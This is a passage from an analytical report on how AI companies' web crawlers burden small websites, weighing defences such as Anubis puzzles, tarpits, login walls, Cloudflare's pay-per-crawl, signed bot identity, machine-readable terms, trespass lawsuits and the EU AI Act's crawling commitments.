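The more pages a visitor opens with one pass, the less computing time each page takes. A person who reads five pages in a week on a site that requires four zeros uses 0.13 seconds of phone time per page. A crawler that fetches 10,000 pages with one pass uses about three millionths of a second per page, some 40,000 times less.

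Suppose instead that a crawler had to solve a new puzzle for every page. At four zeros, a million pages would take the small server 8.7 hours and cost 43 cents, if a processor rents for five cents an hour. Five zeros would cost $7 and six zeros $111. The proxy bill for the same crawl was $300 in the example from the section on generic spiders. So even six zeros, which would make phone users wait nearly three minutes, would add only about a third to the operator's costs. At four zeros, the crawler would spend 0.03 seconds on the puzzle for a page that the small site needs half a second to build.

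Ormandy made a similar calculation for all the sites running Anubis, using the 11,508 people who had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites. By that estimate, the free server could get a week's pass to every one of them in about six minutes. He sympathises with the sites, since crawlers bother his own blog, which runs on a tiny server, but he thinks the puzzle mainly limits the wrong users, people with little computing power.

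In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) calls Anubis a "regressive tax". He argues that a crawler can use one solution for thousands of pages, while each person loses time and battery, and people with weak devices lose the most.

The crawlers have also begun to solve the puzzles. In August 2025, moelf's *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges* pointed to a report of this from Codeberg, a nonprofit code host. Around the same time, Ryabitsev, who helps run git.kernel.org, had evidence that bots were solving puzzles that required five zeros. He wrote that requiring six would leave the site usable only to "extremely patient people". Someone replied that a laptop had already needed more than three minutes to get into the site.

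At the end of August 2026, with Anubis in place, scrapers still kept 14 processor cores busy around the clock across the site's five servers. Ryabitsev calculated that this was more than all legitimate use combined, including people copying whole repositories. The figure doesn't show how much higher the load would be without Anubis.

#### The reply that the script is the real test

Anubis can stop crawlers even when its puzzle is easy, because a crawler that only downloads pages never runs the script that solves it. Anubis also checks that visitors can store cookies, a test that Techaro added in version 1.19.0. When GNOME first turned Anubis on, only 3 percent of requests passed, and the other 97 percent probably didn't fail for lack of computing power.

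Techaro itself calls its puzzle scheme "a hack" and a placeholder in *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the page that visitors see while they wait. In the longer term, it aims to recognise automated browsers by other signs, so that most people never see a puzzle.

If sites block simple crawlers by requiring them to run a script, a harder puzzle mostly makes readers wait longer. A puzzle that requires two zeros would stop the same crawlers as one that requires five, but a phone would solve it in three thousandths of a second instead of ten seconds. The filter gets weaker as more operators switch to crawlers that run scripts, and Ryabitsev's evidence shows that some have. A crawler that runs a whole browser needs far more memory and processor time for each page, which probably costs its operator more than the puzzle.

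A different kind of puzzle may narrow the gap between phones and servers. Xe Iaso, who wrote Anubis, finished work on one in September 2026. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso explains that administrators will be able to choose argon2id, a function that needs a large block of memory for every attempt. A crawler operator can't easily run thousands of attempts at once, because each one needs its own memory. A guide on dnsdoh.art measured a median wait of 1.4 seconds for a puzzle of this kind, against 19 seconds for an ordinary one. Each median comes from only 15 attempts, and the comparison depends on how hard the guide made each puzzle.

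#### Readers who block scripts

Some people turn JavaScript off for privacy or security, and others use text-only browsers that can't run it. Zakaria says Anubis excludes both groups, along with people who use screen readers or news-feed programs. He probably overstates the problem for screen readers, since most of them work through an ordinary browser.

OSNews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option* reported a partial fix in version 1.20.0, a new test that makes the browser reload the page and needs no JavaScript. But under that version's default settings, only visitors with a low suspicion score got this test, and any ordinary browser scored too high. Someone using Firefox with JavaScript turned off would still have been blocked unless the site's administrator had changed the settings.

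The waiting page also asks people to disable JShelter, a browser extension that protects privacy, on the site they want to read. The irritation is plain from the title of a FreeBSD forum thread, *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*

LWN has avoided such tools partly for these readers' sake. Corbet said that readers often thank the site for not requiring JavaScript, and that a surprising number struggle with its credit card form, the only form that does require it.

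### Traps made of junk pages

A crawler trap, or tarpit, offers a crawler an endless supply of worthless pages. Nepenthes builds a maze of files that link only to one another, and Iocaine fills its maze with generated nonsense. A page of nonsense takes much less work to produce than one from a database, and the trap can also send it very slowly. At ten bytes a second, a 10-kilobyte page takes 1,000 seconds, so a crawler running 1,000 loops that each fetch one page at a time would send only one request a second if all were caught. Crawlers usually give up on such slow pages long before a page finishes, and the loop then tries another address.

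Traps suit crawlers that follow every link and ignore robots.txt. UNU reports that OpenAI's crawler is said to have escaped one called Nepenthes. Corbet's colleagues at LWN wrote some code for a trap but doubted that it would help. When thousands of machines each fetch two or three pages, catching one changes little, and sending junk still uses server resources. A commenter suggested using links that only a bot would follow to lure the whole crawler network onto a cheap separate machine. Another replied that the extra machine also costs money, and that crawler operators who got nothing useful from it would return to the real site.

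Ordinary readers seldom see a trap, but search engines and careful crawlers, such as Slatian's, can get caught in one. Some people who run traps also hope that the nonsense the traps serve will spoil AI training data, but that would not help their servers even if it worked.

### Login walls

Requiring an account stops nearly all crawlers, because a program without one gets only the login page, which takes the server little work to send. One commenter under Corbet's article thought scrapers who log in would also have a weaker legal defense, since they could no longer say they took only what the site gives to anyone who asks.

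A login wall turns away the most readers. Someone who follows a search engine link has to register before finding out whether the page is useful. Search engines and archives can't read the pages, and the site's operators learn who reads what. For a public encyclopedia or library catalogue, a login wall would defeat the purpose of being online.

Sites can do less harm to readers by leaving ordinary pages open and requiring a login or a challenge only on the pages that take the most computing work, such as searches and file histories. Code4Lib lists tools that library sites use to challenge visitors on certain pages only, and the XenForo owner got most of the benefit by protecting search. Someone who opens a single article won't notice the restrictions, but they often affect the most serious users, such as a historian working through a catalogue.

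### Search engines, archives and small crawlers

Most of these defences check whether a visitor behaves like a person using a browser. Search engine and archive crawlers don't behave this way, so they depend on exemptions.

The Anubis waiting page includes an instruction to search engines not to list it. In October 2026 one web index held that page in place of a jobs page from AK Press, a book publisher, so a search of the index would not have turned up the vacancies. Careful configuration avoids this. Open Food Facts' *Anubis* describes how the project, a nonprofit database of food products, lowers the suspicion scores of legitimate search engines and logged-in users.

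A crawler can be exempted only if somebody knows about it. Techaro describes its program Anubis as "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it will block smaller scrapers and may hamper the Internet Archive. In August 2026 Techaro prepared a version that lets in Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, by default. Google's crawler is on everybody's exemption list, but a new search engine or a small national archive has to persuade each list-keeper separately. If an archive can't copy a page while it is online, it can't copy it after the site closes.

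Journalists and researchers seldom get exemptions, because they might collect pages only once. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Noble lists finding security flaws and investigating discrimination among the uses of automated access. PatronView itself depends on such access, since Gray builds his database by scraping tax forms, annual reports and museums' donor lists a few times a year. If the museums adopted his rules, they might well block him.

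### Moving behind a CDN

A site that moves behind a commercial CDN gets most of these defences at once, because the CDN applies the owner's rules before it passes a request on. The CDN company also sees traffic to many sites, so it can recognise crawlers that a single site would miss.

Cloudflare is the easiest option for small sites. Gray runs nine rules on a Cloudflare plan that costs $25 a month. His total bill is normally about $90 a month, but heavy scraping once raised it by about 500 percent, to roughly $540. He thinks the same traffic would threaten his site's survival if he rented an ordinary server and paid for its processor time and bandwidth. Techaro, which makes Anubis, tells site owners that most of them can probably get by with Cloudflare instead.

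Corbet didn't want to hand LWN's traffic, and its readers' privacy, to another company. He also feared that anyone running a complex site might eventually have to rely on a few big CDN companies, which probably all have AI projects. Relying on them gives those companies a say in who may crawl the web. For example, one of Gray's rules lets in any bot that Cloudflare has verified, so Cloudflare's judgement replaces his. When a CDN fails, every site behind it also goes down.

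Because so many sites use Cloudflare, its default settings may matter even more than its list of bots. PPC Land reports that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare planned to block training and agent crawlers by default on pages with ads for all new domains, while still allowing search crawlers. Owners can change this setting, but many never will, just as few of the artists on Squarespace had turned on its ban on AI crawlers.

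## Ways to make crawler operators bear the cost

Blocks and puzzles reduce the load on a site, but the site has to run them and its readers have to put up with them. Other proposals try to make crawling more expensive for the operator or to offer a better alternative. A useful test of each proposal is whether it would change what an operator does when that operator can stay anonymous.

In the earlier example, an operator paid $300 to fetch a million pages anonymously through strangers' home connections. If honest crawling costs more than that, some operators will hide to save money, so a site can remove that incentive by offering the same data for less.

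### Better bulk access

A free dump does well on this test because anyone can download it without giving a name. It saves the site work even if the downloader would have ignored robots.txt. But a crawler operator still has to write code to process each site's dump, which usually costs more than crawling the site. Many operators would therefore switch to dumps only if thousands of sites published them in one format.

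Sites can also tell crawlers which pages have changed. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 Cloudflare post, Conroy writes that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare can see when many of these pages change, and it began a research programme to pass that information to AI search companies. In November, Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to the chief executive, OpenAI pays for such hints. OpenAI has its own reason to pay, since each visit it skips saves its computing as well as the site's.

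The hints reduce only the load that comes from cooperating companies. The small site, for example, can build 40 pages a second and receives 60 requests a second. If cooperating crawlers send 20 of those requests and the hints remove half of those 20, the site still gets 50 requests a second. If the hints halve cooperating crawlers' requests, the overload ends only when those crawlers send at least 40 of the 60.

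*Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) proposes a shared store for AI assistants. With the site owner's permission, the store would fetch and clean each version of a page once, then send assistants only the passages they need. In the paper's early experiments, assistants that fetched whole pages processed 100 to 1,000 times as much content as they used. Hua and Xiao note that site owners pay for today's CDNs, although visitors benefit too. The store's customers would be AI companies, so the cost could be split differently, but Hua and Xiao leave the incentives as an open problem. They designed the store for answering questions, and it would do little about training crawls.

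### Wikimedia's paid feed

Because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, Wikimedia sells a service rather than the articles themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation launched in 2021, gives companies complete copies of the articles, a stream of changes and technical support. Petrillo and Müller explain that it is based on the principle that companies should support Wikimedia's infrastructure according to how much they use it.

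Google became a customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined. A July press feature, *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), reports that Wikimedia also slows down some scrapers, which makes the feed easier to sell.

At the prices in the earlier examples, an operator that copied all seven million English Wikipedia articles every week would pay about $167 a year using rented servers, or about $109,000 using home connections. Few companies would buy a feed to save $167, but many would to save $109,000. If Wikimedia slows the rented servers enough, the operator has to choose between buying the feed and paying for home connections. This could work on an anonymous operator too, although the customers that Wikimedia has announced are all companies with reputations to protect.

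Few other sites could copy this arrangement. AI companies find Wikipedia useful enough to sign a contract for it, but a volunteer project with a graphics card database has nobody to negotiate contracts and perhaps no buyers.

### Charging for each page

Cloudflare has built a system that lets a site charge without negotiating. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes it. For each crawler, the site's owner chooses to allow it, block it or charge it. The scheme revives a status code that the web's designers set aside long ago and hardly anyone used, 402 ("Payment Required"). A paid visit works like this:

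1. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare, sets up an account for payments and programs its crawler to sign every request.
2. The crawler requests a page. Cloudflare answers with code 402 and a price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and adds a line agreeing to that price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and confirms the charge.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the site's owner.

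A crawler can skip the refusal by stating in its first request the most its operator will pay. If the page costs less than that, the operator pays only the listed price. An owner can also "charge" a crawler whose operator has no account. This blocks the crawler, but its operator learns that access is for sale.

Cloudflare's December update, *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), lets registered crawlers download a list of the sites that charge. Owners can leave some pages free, and robots.txt, which contains a site's rules for crawlers, is always free.

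Cloudflare's payment scheme was still in a closed test sixteen months after its launch. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a guide from Prebid, an organisation that makes advertising software. The lowest price a site can set is a tenth of a cent. Cloudflare does not say what share it keeps and has not named any crawler that pays.

Charging named crawlers could help a site even at the lowest price, a tenth of a cent per page. Anthropic's search crawler took 420,680 pages from PatronView, the museum donor database, in one week. At that price, Anthropic would have owed $421, more than four times the site's usual monthly bill. Amazon's crawler, which made 117,000 requests a day, would have cost Amazon about $43,000 a year. Either company might have paid, slowed down or left, and any of these would have helped the site.

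The sum looks different for an operator that can hide:

| How the operator gets a million 100-kilobyte pages | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rented servers, if the site lets them in | $0.46 |
| Home connections, at the median price | $300 |
| Paying the lowest charge | $1,000 |

An operator that pays the site for each page spends more than three times as much as one that hides its crawler behind home connections. To match the price of home connections, the charge would have to fall to three hundredths of a cent a page, which is below Cloudflare's minimum. Large files are different because proxy companies charge by the gigabyte. At $3 a gigabyte, fetching any file over about 333 kilobytes through a proxy costs more than the site's charge of a tenth of a cent, so paying the site would be cheaper for many images and long documents.

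To make operators bear the full cost, a charge would have to match the harm. In the earlier example, crawling a million pages cost the site and its readers between $500 and $5,000, or 0.05 to 0.5 cents a page. The lowest charge, 0.1 cents a page, would be twice the smaller figure but only a fifth of the larger one.

Cloudflare is adding other ways to pay. Its *Pay Per Use* (2026), published on September 30, describes a test scheme in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and pay for that use. The same day, Cloudflare announced its Monetization Gateway, which charges AI agents small amounts in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the gateway was open only to selected US buyers and sellers, and that Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early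 2027.

### Signed identity

A site can charge a crawler by name only if nobody else can use that name. The usual solution is Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests. The operator creates two linked keys, which are long numbers, then keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website. For each request, the crawler uses the secret key to compute a signature over details such as the requested site's name and an expiry time. The server checks the signature with the published key, and an impostor without the secret key cannot produce one that passes.

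Since the signature covers the site's name, someone who intercepts it cannot use it on another site. In Cloudflare's example, the signature expires after an hour and includes a random value that lets the server reject a second use. Cloudflare's December 2025 update also requires the crawler to include its price offer in the signature, so nobody can change the amount in transit.

Chowdhury found that checking a signature takes about 0.12 milliseconds on one processor, roughly one four-thousandth of the half second that the small site needs to build a page. A site could therefore refuse a signed crawler with little computation, or admit it at an agreed speed.

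Signatures let a site admit the real GPTBot without admitting other crawlers that copy its name. They don't help against a crawler that poses as a human reader, because readers' browsers don't sign requests either. Chowdhury accepts that no protocol can force a program to sign its requests.

In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let AI agents pay for access, with proof of identity optional, according to Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. But the site still has to work out which visitors to charge. If it charges only crawlers, a crawler that looks like a human reader gets in free.

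A site can avoid this problem by refusing unsigned visitors. Chowdhury suggests doing so only on pages that take the server a lot of work to build. An anonymous crawler would have to identify itself to get those pages, so the proposal passes the test. But readers would be turned away too unless the site gave them another way in, such as an account, so the result resembles a login wall on the search page.

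### Terms and preferences that machines can read

Several groups want sites to state their conditions in more detail than robots.txt allows. A group of publishers and web companies introduced Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file. The file lists the AI uses the site permits and what the site wants in return, which might be credit, a subscription, or a payment per crawl or per answer. A nonprofit collective offers to negotiate for its members, much as music rights organisations do for songwriters.

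Chowdhury's terms.txt sets conditions for each part of a site and each purpose. A code host might publish this:

```
Path: /blame/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: search deny
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.01 USD/request
```

Here, an unsigned visitor to the "blame" pages has to sign its requests, search crawlers must stay out, and a crawler collecting training data pays a cent a page. Terms like these suit overloaded sites better than a single price because a site can charge more for pages that take more work to serve. Any server can run the checks, so the site doesn't need Cloudflare. The server also signs a receipt for each page it sends, which gives both sides a record of who took what and for what stated purpose.

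The IETF, the standards body behind robots.txt, is working on standards that all crawlers could use. Its AI Preferences group is writing a common vocabulary for allowing or refusing AI uses, and a way to state those preferences in robots.txt and in a server's responses. A separate draft on best practices for crawlers, which Chen and colleagues cite, advises operators to name themselves in the User-Agent, though they can still give a false name. None of these documents had become a finished standard by December 2026.

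| Proposal | What it gives a site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences (IETF) | Shared words for allowed and refused uses | Working group drafts, revised in August |
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Proof of who runs a crawler | Working group draft, adopted on September 1 |
| Crawler best practices (IETF) | Advice for operators to follow | Draft |
| RSL | Licences and prices | Version 1.0, published by its own group in December 2025 |
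| terms.txt | Prices and rules for each path, with checks | Prototype by one researcher |

The AI Preferences group's charter leaves out enforcement and proof of identity. Without proof of identity, a site owner who finds the site's text in an AI model can't show which visit the text came from, so nobody can hold the operator to the site's preference.

An operator can sign a false statement, so a signature alone doesn't make a preference enforceable. If a company says its crawler is for search and then trains a model on the pages, the signature proves only that the company made the claim. Receipts could expose some lies. For example, a "search" crawler that takes a million pages and never sends any readers would look suspicious. Cloudflare already withdraws its verified status from bots that abuse such signals. That penalty matters to a company that wants to return under its own name, but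 has little effect on one that never identified itself.

### Lawsuits over harm to servers

A court could make an operator pay even if no protocol does. The oldest US cases on crawling rest on trespass to chattels, a claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. A server counts as such property, so a site can make the claim without owning the copyright in its pages, which would suit a project whose content is free.

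In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California barred a company from crawling eBay without permission. Bidder's Edge copied auction listings so its users could compare prices across auction sites. It sent about 100,000 requests a day, and by eBay's count these made up at most 1.53 percent of the requests eBay received. eBay blocked 169 of the addresses it thought the company was using, but Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with proxy servers.

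A load of 1.53 percent hardly slows a large site, but the judge reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could continue, other companies would start crawling too, and together they would harm eBay's service. About 65 more crawlers of the same size would have doubled eBay's traffic. The same reasoning applies well to AI crawlers, since 50 operators can overload a site with each using only 3 percent of its capacity. The companies settled before an appeals court could rule.

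*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) made such claims harder to win in California. Ken Hamidi, who used to work at Intel, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees over 21 months. The state's supreme court ruled for him, four to three, because his emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. The majority contrasted his emails with the large volume of traffic that spammers and robots send. An overloaded site could still win, but it would need evidence that the crawler had impaired its server or was likely to.

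The court also refused to count the time Intel's staff spent reading the emails and trying to block them. This matters for crawler cases because staff time is often a site's largest cost. SourceHut's founder could point to dozens of outages a week, which look like impairment. A site whose engineers work every night to keep it running might have a weaker claim than one that crashed.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, X, formerly Twitter, sued a proxy and data company for copying public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024, finding that X had given no facts to support its claim of harm to its servers. He also held that X could not use state law to control the copying and sale of its users' public posts, because that would conflict with federal copyright law. In November he let X amend its complaint with more detail about the strain on its servers. The decision is fairly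 encouraging for sites that complain only about load, because it treated server harm separately from control of the posts.

Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic included a trespass claim. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. If so, the bots took many months to send about as many requests as Bidder's Edge sent in a day. Reddit may have a good argument that Anthropic broke its word, but a site that large would struggle to show that so few requests impaired anything.

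Some newer suits do not rely on showing harm. Google's case against SerpApi, which scrapes search results, and Reddit's October 2025 case against SerpApi, Oxylabs, Perplexity and another company use a US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical barriers. The law requires a real barrier, so in December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken it by ignoring robots.txt, which he compared to a keep-off-the-grass sign. A login or a challenge may give a site a better case. The law would not help public-domain projects such as SQLite, because it protects only copyrighted works.

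These claims pose little threat to an operator that nobody can find. US courts let plaintiffs sue unnamed defendants and demand records from companies that may know who they are, and a proxy company's billing records could identify a customer. Suing the proxy or scraping company is simpler. Google's actions against proxy networks in 2026 showed that a court order can temporarily disrupt a whole supply of hidden connections. Unlike Google, though, LWN probably could not afford the lawyers.

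### The European commitment

European Union rules apply to AI developers, which have to put their names on their products, so using an anonymous crawler gives them less protection there. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright owners who reserve their rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out what that involves. Its signatories promise that crawlers collecting training data for them, including those run by other companies, will read and follow robots.txt.

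OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't include the promise about robots.txt. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

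The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, a large company lists the top tenth of the websites it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. If a site that had banned every crawler appeared on such a list, its owner would know which company to ask about it, even if the requests had come from a million homes. But a small volunteer site is unlikely to reach the top tenth, and the template requires much less detail about data that the developer bought from a broker. This gives developers a reason to buy from brokers and ask few questions.

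The commitment does less to reduce server load, because a crawler that follows robots.txt can still overload a site. It also covers only training data, so it doesn't apply when an assistant fetches a page to answer one person's question.

### The case against charging

Charging crawlers per page could strengthen the companies that cause the most traffic. Chan fetched a billion pages for $462. At a tenth of a cent per page, the same crawl would cost $1 million, over 2,000 times as much. A leading AI developer could easily pay that, but a university group or a new search engine could not. The large developers also have copies they made before sites charged.

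The money would also go mostly to large publishers. Rijo reports that direct contracts with AI companies, worth up to $50 million a year, go largely to the biggest groups. A site the size of LWN, with 750,000 pages, would earn $750 before Cloudflare's share if an operator paid the lowest charge to crawl every page once.

Archives and researchers would suffer if sites charged every crawler alike. At the lowest charge, Common Crawl would pay $2 million a month to copy two billion pages. If Common Crawl stopped visiting sites that charge, the load on those sites could rise, as it can when a site bans Common Crawl's crawler.

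Chowdhury answers that sites are already shutting these groups out by accident. He cites an audit of 14,000 websites by Longpre and colleagues, which found that in a single year, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Since robots.txt doesn't distinguish research crawlers from commercial ones, owners who wanted to refuse AI companies could end up refusing archives too. Pay per crawl lets an owner exempt particular crawlers, and terms.txt has separate categories for archives and research. This is a fair reply, but it relies on owners using the exemptions. An AI developer could also call its crawling research, and the site would have no way to check.

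Publishers also object that a charge for each visit pays them too little. Rijo, summarizing the Prebid guide, notes that a crawler pays once for a page even if its operator uses the stored copy to answer many questions. Chen and colleagues point out that the publisher cannot see how many answers each copy was used for. For this reason, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", and Cloudflare is moving toward payment for each use.

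Charging per visit, though, reflects server load better than charging per use. A site's server does work when a crawler requests a page, but not when an assistant quotes a stored copy. Charging per visit gives operators a reason to keep their copies, skip unchanged pages and fix crawlers that get stuck in loops. Charging per use removes that incentive. If a crawler fetched a page every six hours for a year and the page was never used in an answer, its operator would owe nothing for 1,460 requests.
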